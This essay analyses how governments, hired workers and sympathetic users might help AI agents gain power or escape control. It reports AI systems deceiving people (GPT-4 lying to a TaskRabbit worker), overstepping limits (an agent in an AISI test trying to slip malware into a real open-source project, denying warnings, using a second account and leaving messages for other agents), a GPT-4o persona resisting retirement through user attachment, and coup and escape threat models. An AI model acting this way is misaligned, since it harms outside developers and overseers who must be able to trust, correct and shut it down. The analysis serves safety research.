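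Restraint can also survive in the most tempting case if the game repeats every year. A state that rushes alone gains 5 points in the first year, but if its rival follows, it loses 10 in every later year, so even a fairly impatient government should hold back. This only works if each side can see what the other is doing, and satellites that can count missile silos can't show what an AI agent is permitted to do inside a military network. Both sides must also expect that the loser could retaliate in later years, which someone who believes that "whoever wins SI wins" does not.

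In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that can skimp on safety to finish first. They found that the race can become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities, since a team that learns it is slightly behind may cut corners to catch up. The US-China channel seems more useful than sharing information about capabilities, because it is for reporting accidents. Keeping a human in major military decisions is a relatively easy promise for now, because neither country gains much from letting an AI start a major operation on its own. If faster decisions begin to win battles, both countries will have more to gain from breaking that promise.

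### Savings, and what governments actually authorise

Albania is the best-known example of a government claiming to have put an AI in office. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then an assistant on a government website, as a cabinet member that would "manage and award all public tenders", according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025). Four days later the president approved a cabinet that didn't include Diella. The president's decree instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister", as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports. DW found no evidence that Diella made any real decisions.

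Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees, and the Constitutional Court rejected the challenge in October 2026. Its reasoning, published in November, gave Diella even less authority than the decree seemed to. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) reports that the court called it a platform with no legal personality or capacity to act independently. The court held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that the official who holds a power remains responsible for using it. Institutions must also be able to suspend such a system if there is a risk of manipulated data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

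Diella therefore has no legal authority, but its practical influence may grow. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë, siguri*, a government page, Rama says that work is about to start on a new procurement system. Diella would gather bidders' records from more than 40 public registers and supervise the technical specifications, price ceilings and evaluation of bids. People would still make the decisions. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that when Rama presented the plan, he also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand.

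The right to check by hand is valuable because the official's final signature may be a weak safeguard. If an AI has helped write the specifications and rank the bids, an official who signs 100 awards in an eight-hour day will probably approve nearly all of them, since he has less than five minutes for each. A losing bidder has more time and a much stronger motive to find a mistake.

Albania's government hopes to automate work and cut costs. According to EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, Rama also intends to rely heavily on AI to speed up the country's entry into the Union. He says that software will end favoritism in what he calls a "country of cousins". But El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that prosecutors placed the director of the agency that built Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest in a case that includes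 allegations of rigged tenders, a form of the favoritism that software is supposed to end.

The United Arab Emirates has made bigger promises. In 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a national AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. In April 2026 he set a target of running half of the government's sectors, services and operations on AI agents within two years. Neither the advisory role nor the target by itself gives an AI system formal power to make decisions, such as refusing someone a permit. The target is also vague, since renewing a parking permit and revoking a residence visa each count as one service. Still, the Emirates has money, a small population and few people who can block a plan, so it may go further than Albania. A sign of this would be a rule that lets an agent's decision take effect before an official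 has seen it.

### Military access

Armed forces want AI agents because agents can read more reports than any human staff and react faster. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes a project called Agent Network to develop agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and another project to put agents into ordinary office work. The strategy argues that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", which is the same reasoning as in the first payoff table.

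Existing rules do not prohibit such projects. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Frudd reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, while two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgment have not passed.

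The January strategy called for contracts that let the military use AI models for any lawful purpose, which led to an open dispute with Anthropic. The company had a contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude was already running on classified networks. It refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that pick and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough for such weapons. It also feared that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, a capability the law had not yet adapted to.

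The Pentagon said it did not intend to do either of these things, and that existing law and policy already restricted them. It objected to giving a private company a veto over lawful operations. A commander can't phone a supplier during a crisis to ask whether its software will perform a task, and voters can remove a government but not a company's management.

In late February, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to give way, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

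The Pentagon has the better argument about who should set military policy. But it could have bought from someone else without punishing Anthropic, and other suppliers learned from the punishment that setting limits can be expensive. The Pentagon's argument also depends on the model doing what commanders want. Anthropic's warning about reliability is a reason for caution whoever sets the policy, and it applies especially to agents, because some have already broken out of the systems where their developers were testing them.

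### Staff who cannot refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove one of the oldest obstacles to seizing power, the need for many people to cooperate. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and they sometimes refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. With enough capable AI systems in the army and the administration, a plotter would not need the consent of soldiers and officials.

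Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could openly install AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI developer could build a secret loyalty into a model that many institutions use, and the loyalty could pass to later models once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. Or a small group could keep for itself a system that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control access to the most powerful ones.

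All three scenarios end with a human in charge. The AI could end up in charge instead, through steps that each make sense to the ruler:

1. He replaces officers and officials who might disobey with AI systems that he believes are loyal.
2. The people he removes are also the ones who could have noticed a fault in the systems or switched them off.
3. He now learns about the country from the same systems that carry out his orders, so he can't easily check either.
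4. His wishes and the systems' behavior come apart. Training may have produced a slightly different goal from the one he wanted, as with the agent that went to the coin's old place. Or he dies, and the systems continue to protect a regime with nobody at its head.
5. No parliament, court or army has enough power left to remove them.

Something similar has happened with human soldiers. The sultans of Egypt bought Mamluks, enslaved boys from distant lands, and trained them as soldiers because they had no local families or allies to be loyal to. In 1250, soon after the death of a sultan who had bought many of them, Mamluks killed his heir and took power, and Mamluks went on to rule Egypt for more than 250 years. The comparison is imperfect, since the Mamluks had ambitions and an AI might not. But the sultan made the same calculation as the ruler in the example, and he had weakened everyone else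 who could have stopped his guards.

Diella has a harmless version of the same appeal. It told the Albanian parliament that it had no relatives to favor and, according to El País, that "my loyalty is mathematical", although the decree had put it under the prime minister.

There are good reasons to doubt that any ruler could do this soon. Tanks and aircraft still need people to fuel and repair them, and replacing an officer corps takes years, which gives the officers time to notice. A suspicious ruler may also trust a relative more than a model trained by foreign engineers. These objections apply most strongly to an army whose AI systems are openly loyal to the ruler. A plotter who hid a loyalty in a model would not need to purge anyone, because institutions would install the model themselves for ordinary reasons. But the plotter would have to make the hidden loyalty work reliably and keep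 anyone from finding it, which is a hard technical problem.

### Would a state shelter a runaway AI?

There is no documented case of a state knowingly sheltering an AI that had escaped its developer, but the idea isn't far-fetched, because states have long protected useful people whom other countries wanted. After 1945 the United States brought over German rocket engineers to work on its missiles, and for years Russia has tolerated ransomware gangs that attack foreigners.

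Countries that can't build a frontier model would be the most tempted to help an autonomous AI. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, but running a copy takes far fewer, so export controls on chips make a finished model more valuable to the countries they target. North Korea is the obvious candidate because it is under heavy sanctions and already funds part of its budget by hacking. The FBI holds it responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit in 2025. An AI that is good at breaking into computers would be very valuable to such a government, which could offer it servers that no foreign court can seize in return.

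However, the host would be taking in a system that has already escaped its last owner and could escape again. It could keep the AI on a closed network, but an AI that hacks foreign banks needs an outside connection, which it could use to escape. Other countries might also hold the host responsible for whatever the AI did. A state would probably do better to steal a copy of an ordinary model, which offers much of the benefit and is less likely to resist control. Sheltering an escaped AI makes most sense to a government that is desperate or wrongly thinks it has the AI under control.

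### Why states want to keep control

The obvious objection is that no institution has more to lose than a state. An AI that escapes human control threatens the government first, because the government controls the army, the police and the power to cut off electricity. Authoritarian rulers should be especially wary, since they already spend heavily to prevent anyone else in the country from organising. Xi's insistence on human control is probably sincere for this reason, and Bessent's readiness to discuss uncontrollable agents with China suggests that the US government also sees the danger.

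This is a strong argument against the idea that a government would knowingly free an AI. It is weaker against the other cases, in which governments grant access because they believe they will stay in control. In the payoff table, both states dislike catastrophe but may rush anyway. The people who grant access also have different interests from the state. A general who connects an agent to his network gets faster planning this year, and a minister who automates an office gets the savings in his budget, while any loss of control would harm everyone and might happen under their successors.

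States have a good record of controlling nuclear weapons. No government is known to have lost control of one to an outside group, and nuclear states have paid for locks, codes and guards that make the weapons slower to use. These restrictions interfere with little because warheads sit unused on an ordinary day. But an AI agent is useful only while it is working, so every restriction makes it less useful each day, and officials will notice.

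## People who are hired, deceived or persuaded by an AI

Nearly all the patrons, builders, companies and governments in the earlier sections knew they were dealing with an AI. An agent can also get help from people who don't know this, or who know it but don't know what the help is for. They usually have much less to give than a bank or an army, but there are billions of them, and they can do things software can't, such as carry a parcel or show a passport at a counter.

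### A crime in harmless pieces

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, imagines a user who asks an AI agent to help him rob a bank. The agent splits the job into parts and hires people, whom Krook calls "taskers", on a freelance site. One rents a van, another drives it to an address, and another teaches the user to pick locks. Because renting a van is an ordinary task, the tasker who does it has no reason to suspect a robbery.

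English law has long treated a person who unknowingly helps commit a crime as a tool, and put the blame on whoever used them. This is called the innocent agent principle. In one case, a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child. His wife was not guilty, because she didn't know about the poison.

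If the planner is an AI, the blame has nowhere to go, because the law treats software as property that cannot intend anything. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term that Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm done by machines whose makers could not foresee what they would do. He works through five scenarios and asks who could be criminally liable in each:

| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
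|---|---|---|---|
| The agent turns to crime by itself | No | No | If he knew |
| The user orders the crime | Yes | Possibly, for negligence | If he knew |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | If he knew |
| Several users instruct the agent | Depends on intent | Unlikely | If he knew |
| Agents instruct other agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | If he knew |

In the first scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it sets up a pyramid scheme, hiring people to register a company and organise its meetings. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the workers may have thought they were helping an ordinary business. Krook concludes that nobody would then be guilty, even though the victims lost their money. If the user can't be traced, the workers may be the only people the police can find, and Krook expects strong pressure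 to hold them responsible.

Krook counts 20 outcomes, one for each party in each scenario. The party is clearly liable in one, may be liable in ten depending on knowledge, intent or negligence, and is not liable, or unlikely to be, in nine. This makes the gap look wider than it is, because five of the nine are the AI itself, which nobody expects to be put on trial. The other four are among the 15 outcomes for people and companies, and only three of them are "no" rather than "unlikely". A victim could also sue the user for damages, often without having to prove intent. Courts have long had to decide how far employers answer for the methods of people they hire to make money. Krook accepts that negligence law could cover more cases as the dangers of agents become common knowledge, and he proposes new forms of liability for the rest.

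One case shows that the gap is real, though. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin and planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot told him that this was "very wise" and that he could do it. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went there. A human friend who wrote the same messages could have faced prosecution as an accessory.

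An agent may find it harder to keep a whole crew ignorant. Suppose each worker independently has a 5% chance of realising that something is wrong. The chance that nobody does is 77% with five workers and 36% with 20. Splitting a plan into smaller tasks makes each one look more innocent but adds people who might notice. A worker who suspects a crime and avoids asking about it may still be liable, since courts can treat wilful ignorance as knowledge. But the prosecutor would have to prove that he suspected something, and a worker who keeps his doubts to himself leaves little evidence of them.

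### What agents have paid people to do

Agents can already hire people through Fiverr or Upwork if a user gives them a login and a payment card. RentAHuman, which Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched in February 2026, was built specifically for agents to hire people. People list their skills and rates, and agents can search the listings and post jobs without using the website. Early offers included $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign", according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Krook quotes an advertisement for someone to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

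The best numbers come from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), for which Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 jobs visible on the site on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them. This doesn't prove that an AI decided to post them, because a person can also use a script, but some accounts posted new jobs a minute or less apart. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the jobs paid under $10. One account offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the location attached. Another wrote "I need a body" and offered $90 for the design of a robot shell.

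Very little of this money seems to have reached anyone. The site claimed 539,000 registered workers, and the 303 jobs had room for about 12,000. Between 0.8% and 2.4% of those places were filled, a range that reflects inconsistent totals given by Mehta and Deshkumar. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page for a job and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter says he also "didn't make a single cent". Andon Labs' agent Luna hired two shop workers in San Francisco, which is better evidence that an AI can employ people, though Luna relied on a company to pay their wages.

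The number of applications is more worrying than the payments. Mehta and Deshkumar sorted about 35 of the jobs into six kinds of abuse, such as opening accounts in bulk or sitting job interviews under someone else's name. A typical job on the site attracted 29 applications, but one of the jobs creating accounts attracted 87, a request for help with one-time login codes attracted 79, and a posting linked to the fake interviews attracted 72. Applying takes a few clicks and some applicants may have been bots, so these figures don't show how many people would have done the work. Still, they suggest that a dubious job description puts off fewer people than one might hope.

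Human employers offer such work too. Earlier researchers found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse of this sort, a larger share than on RentAHuman. The new risk is that workers may not know whether their employer is a person or software. RentAHuman's data labelled the poster as "human" for 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 that software had posted. One automated system posted seven jobs that involved telephoning a public library and sending the answers straight to a program. These jobs were probably harmless, but a caller gathering information for a fraud might get much the same instructions and would have no way to tell the difference.

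### Sellers who never learn who is buying

A smart contract guarantees payment, as the first section explained, so a seller doesn't have to trust an anonymous buyer. This makes help much cheaper for the agent. Suppose a job costs the seller $100 in time and materials. If he thinks an anonymous buyer has a 50% chance of paying, he needs an offer of at least $200 to break even, and at 10% he needs $1,000. If payment is certain, he can accept anything over $100. RentAHuman also advertised held payments, but these did little to protect workers because the guarantee started only once an employer accepted someone. An employer could collect the results with the applications and then close the job without choosing anyone.

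Guaranteed payment also removes one of the seller's reasons to find out who the buyer is. A shop that sells on credit checks its customers mainly to make sure they will pay. A seller of computing time who already has his money lacks that reason, and may never learn who the buyer is unless the law makes him check. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, point out that a smart contract can also outlast the agent. If an agent used one to offer a reward for a crime and was then shut down, the reward could still attract people who never knew that an AI had posted it.

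They also list reasons to expect less trouble. Sellers eventually want ordinary money, and the exchanges that provide it often check identities. Stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, and investigators can follow payments on a public ledger. A contract also needs a way to verify delivery. This is fairly easy for a file but much harder for a physical task, where the contract has to rely on an outside report that somebody could fake. Irreversible payment is risky for the agent too. One agent meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. So these contracts probably help an agent most with buying ordinary digital supplies such as computing time, whose sellers would have nothing to hide from the police and little reason to suspect the buyer.

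### How persuasive is AI?

Some people who would refuse a job at any price might agree if someone gave them a good reason. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well AI persuades people. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a human.

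The AI systems shifted opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did. They beat the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. After two more four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, they still trailed the AI systems by about four points.

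The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought their partner had lied had almost nothing to do with how many of its claims were inaccurate.

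The fourth experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

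### From a charity to a suspicious request

An AI that is three times as good at fundraising wouldn't necessarily find three times as many accomplices, because a fundraiser can raise more by getting larger gifts as well as more donors. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Even if all those extra donors had given the whole pound, they would account for only 6p of the AI's lead of nearly 15p. At least half of the lead therefore came from larger gifts by people who would have given something anyway.

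The request was also very easy to grant, because Save the Children is a famous charity, a university was running the study, and the participants had only just received the money. Nobody risked a job or a prison sentence. A systems administrator whom an AI asks to leave a server running has far more to lose, and he can wait a day and ask a colleague. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the results may differ when the stakes are higher.

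When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about help that has to continue, such as hiding an AI on one's own computer for a year, because the helper can change his mind at any time, but much less so about help that takes a minute, such as giving away a password.

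But an agent could disguise a suspicious request by asking for money for a sick child or for an urgent repair to a company's servers. The person would then face a decision much like the one in the experiment. Participants rarely spotted false claims, so the study is probably a fair guide to how people respond to disguised requests. It is weak evidence of how many would help if they knew the truth. The experiment also can't be used to estimate the rate of helping or the rate of reporting in the race described in the first section, because nobody in it had anything to report.

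### A worker who asked who was asking

The best-known case of an AI deceiving a stranger dates from early 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had asked the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

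The researchers gave GPT-4 the task, suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser, which the model couldn't do, so it is wrong to say, as people often do, that GPT-4 thought of the whole scheme and carried it out alone. But GPT-4 did come up with the lie, which is the part that matters here. The worker asked exactly the right question, but an AI could easily answer it falsely, and he had no way to check. He also had little reason to try for a job worth a few dollars.

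### A maintainer who looked at the code

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise on a simulated company network 122 times, using several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5, with nobody guiding it, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

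During a test, Claude Mythos 5 found a real open-source project whose name resembled something in the exercise, and wrongly concluded that tampering with the project would get it into the simulated network. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes what followed over 34 hours. The agent offered the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, a genuine bug fix with malware hidden in it. A bystander read the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent denied this, tried to erase the evidence, and used a second account to vouch for the first. It wrote, "I don't think your warning is fair," according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). The maintainer rejected the change.

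The public versions of these models would be less likely to do this, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In a passage of its technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model realised it was dealing with real people. This makes the episode weaker evidence of ill intent, but the maintainer would have let real malware into a real program whatever the agent believed.

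The bystander and the maintainer succeeded where the TaskRabbit worker failed because they examined what the stranger was offering. They didn't need to know the stranger was an AI, since the code was malicious whoever had written it. This defence works only when the danger is visible in the thing itself, and inspecting a van won't reveal that the person renting it plans to rob a bank.

This case is also weak evidence about people in general, because the agent approached only two maintainers. Neither helped, but even if 78% of maintainers would have given in, two refusals in a row would still happen 5% of the time. Maintainers are also unusually hard to fool, because checking strangers' code is part of their job, and one of these two had help from a bystander. The agent was also impatient. In a similar scheme against XZ Utils, a program used in much of the world's server software, somebody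 spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust while other accounts, probably fake, pressed him to accept help. He eventually shared control of the project. An engineer discovered the resulting back door in March 2024, partly by luck, when he investigated why logging in was taking half a second longer than usual. No one has shown that an AI was involved, but an AI could carry out equally patient schemes against hundreds of projects at once.

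An AI agent can also publicly attack someone who refuses it. Krook describes an agent that wrote and published a "personalized hit piece" about a programmer who had rejected its code. The programmer saw the piece as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. A volunteer reviewer who expects such an attack may find it easier to approve a change that looks fine, or to stop volunteering.

The refusal did not stop the agent either. When people on the project's page pointed out the malware, the agent replaced the code with a new version and carried on. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that it also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and that later agents found and followed them. AISI shut everything down within about an hour of noticing strange traffic on its own network. The bystander's warning was clear and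 correct, but it was addressed to the project's maintainer, and nothing on the page showed that the account belonged to an AI or that a British government institute could switch it off.

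## People who help out of attachment, moral concern or belief in succession

Some people knowingly help an AI because they want it to have what it needs. They may be fond of a particular AI, think that it can suffer, or believe that AI should succeed humanity. One person can have all of these motives, but they lead to different demands. Someone attached to a chatbot mostly wants it to keep running, which its developer can arrange without giving up any control. Someone who worries about its suffering wants people to treat it well. Only someone who wants AI to succeed humanity has a reason to want humans to lose control.

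### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many users loved its warm, rather flattering manner. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from the model menu. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February despite a second round of protests.

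A petition to save GPT-4o gathered over 21,000 signatures (Small, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, 2026). Users threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model*, 2026), and some were planning demonstrations outside OpenAI's headquarters (PiunikaWeb, 2026). OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It gave no head count, but 0.1% of every 100 million users is 100,000 people. The share was also bound to be small if free users could no longer choose the model.

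*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the largest study of the protest, covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, collected between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it. Among the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% wanted access to the model. Only 976, or 3.5%, asked for long-term preservation or a way to use the model independently, such as releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that people could run it themselves. The language model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and Wu has not finished checking the results. The percentages are therefore rough, but the gap between 42% and 3.5% is probably too wide for sorting errors to explain.

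In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days of protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work. One user said of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Lai thinks this explains why people fought OpenAI instead of moving to another chatbot. If a companion exists only on one company's servers, users can save it only by pressuring that company.

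This is frustrating for the users but reassuring for safety, because people can't run a model elsewhere without its weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o. They could imitate the model or reach it through OpenAI, but they couldn't keep the original running themselves. If a model's weights are open, a single admirer with enough hardware could keep a copy running for years.

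The first protest won GPT-4o about six more months on OpenAI's servers, which almost certainly cost far more than Andreessen's $50,000 gift to Truth Terminal. During that time, the model only answered its users. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers such attachment a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The concern seems reasonable, since a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw needs to withdraw a model quickly, and thousands of grieving customers make that harder. However, OpenAI's decision in February shows that a company can retire a model despite such opposition.

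Most of the protesters were also asking to keep buying a product. One petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, with 1,196 signatures, called for a "Legacy Access" switch in the paid version. The campaign's press release called GPT-4o's retirement the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset" (#keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026)), which sounds more like an objection to losing a valuable asset than a plan to free the model.

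### People who work for a chatbot persona

Some users went beyond signing petitions and began to speak on behalf of a chatbot persona. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a search for such users through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mainly on Reddit. The cases multiplied in April 2025, and nearly all involved ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o. Typically, users announced that they had "awakened" their AI, posted its manifesto and soon wrote about little else. Lopez calls the personas Spiral Personas because they often referred to spirals.

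Many of these users then took on projects for their personas. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* says that projects began in about 30% of cases. Users spread "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot, and saved "spores", files that describe a persona in enough detail to restart it on another model. They founded forums, campaigned for AI rights, and posted manifestos in the hope that developers would train later models on them. Some carried messages between two personas by copying and pasting. In one exchange the personas switched to base64, a text encoding that looks like gibberish to a human reader, so the users presumably no longer knew what they were passing on.

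These people gave their personas accounts, an audience and a way to communicate with other AIs, and nobody paid them. It is hard to tell from this evidence how common this is, because Lopez searched by hand for cases that fitted a pattern, had no random sample or comparison group, and could see only what people chose to post. The 30% is a share of people who had already developed such a persona, not of ChatGPT users in general.

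It is also hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot was leading. Lopez tried several seeds and found that about half worked, even on GPT-5, which is some evidence that the prompts work as claimed. But someone who pastes in a prompt for awakening an AI wants a mystical answer, and a chatbot trained to please users will provide one. Lopez accepts that users often set out to get this behavior.

One commenter objected that the word "parasite" misses the obvious explanation that these people believe a sentient being is in trouble and are trying to help it. Lopez replied that altruism and curiosity explain much of what they do, but so does an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI encouraged. Both could be right, since people who help a cause often enjoy feeling chosen. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, asks what the comparison with parasites would predict. Testing such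 predictions would be more useful than collecting more examples.

After decoding messages in which the personas favored non-violence and preserving life, Lopez also began storing spores in an encrypted archive as a gesture of good will, and offered to run some of them in a community if funding could be found. This does very little harm, because a spore is only text and has no abilities beyond those of the model that reads it. But it shows that a person can suspect an AI of exploiting people and still feel some obligation towards it.

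### Blake Lemoine and the argument from suffering

In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, had come to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He published a transcript including LaMDA's reply that being turned off "would be exactly like death for me". Lemoine wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before running experiments on it. He invited a lawyer to represent it and complained about Google to the staff of a congressional committee. Google put him on leave, said its reviewers had found no support for his claims, and fired him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules.

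LaMDA's statements were weak evidence that it had feelings. Google had trained it on enormous amounts of human writing, in which people often say that they fear death, and Lemoine asked leading questions, such as whether it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. LaMDA was also primitive by today's standards, and an employee who talks to a 2026 model for months will hear much better arguments.

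The case for helping a confined AI goes roughly like this:

1. If a being can suffer, its suffering matters, whatever it is made of.
2. Confining, altering or deleting such a being against its interests is wrong without a good reason.
3. Some AI systems may be able to suffer, and nobody can currently rule it out.
4. Developers confine, alter and delete AI systems all the time, mostly for commercial reasons.
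5. Therefore someone who is able to free an AI may do so, or even ought to.

The first four steps are at least respectable. Lopez also estimates how large the stakes could be. If ChatGPT had 190 million daily users who each started one chat a day, and GPT-4o handled 65% of those chats, the model would have taken part in about 15.8 billion chats in the 128 days from the start of April to its first removal. Even if each chat had 0.01% of the moral weight of a person, together they would matter as much as 1.58 million people.

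The argument fails at the last step. Freeing one copy of GPT-4o would have done nothing for the other 15.8 billion chats. It might not have helped the copy either, since a stranger running the model on their own computer could do whatever they liked with it. Small probabilities also count against releasing an AI. If release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss is 800,000 lives.

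Researchers who take AI welfare seriously generally don't recommend release. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argue that people may owe misaligned AIs compensation for restrictions that protect the public, and that the case for paying it is strongest once intense safety measures are no longer needed. They suggest storing copies of early AIs so that people can compensate them later. Their proposal treats an AI as something that people can wrong, but keeps it confined while it is dangerous. Health authorities can similarly isolate a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis, even though he has full moral status.

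Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025) that many safety measures, including constant surveillance and deception, would raise serious ethical questions if used on humans. They find a moderately strong tension between safety and welfare and recommend looking for measures that serve both. Anthropic adopted one such measure in November 2025, when it promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. This avoids destroying the model, which can't harm anyone while it isn't running.

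A committed helper could answer that the companies that profit from confining AIs also decide when the danger has passed. That is a good reason to want outside inspectors with real authority, rather than to leave the decision to one employee, especially one who has had long conversations with a system that may be trying to leave. No one has reported that Lemoine tried to copy LaMDA, and he took his complaint to lawyers, politicians and the press.

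### The view that AI should inherit the future

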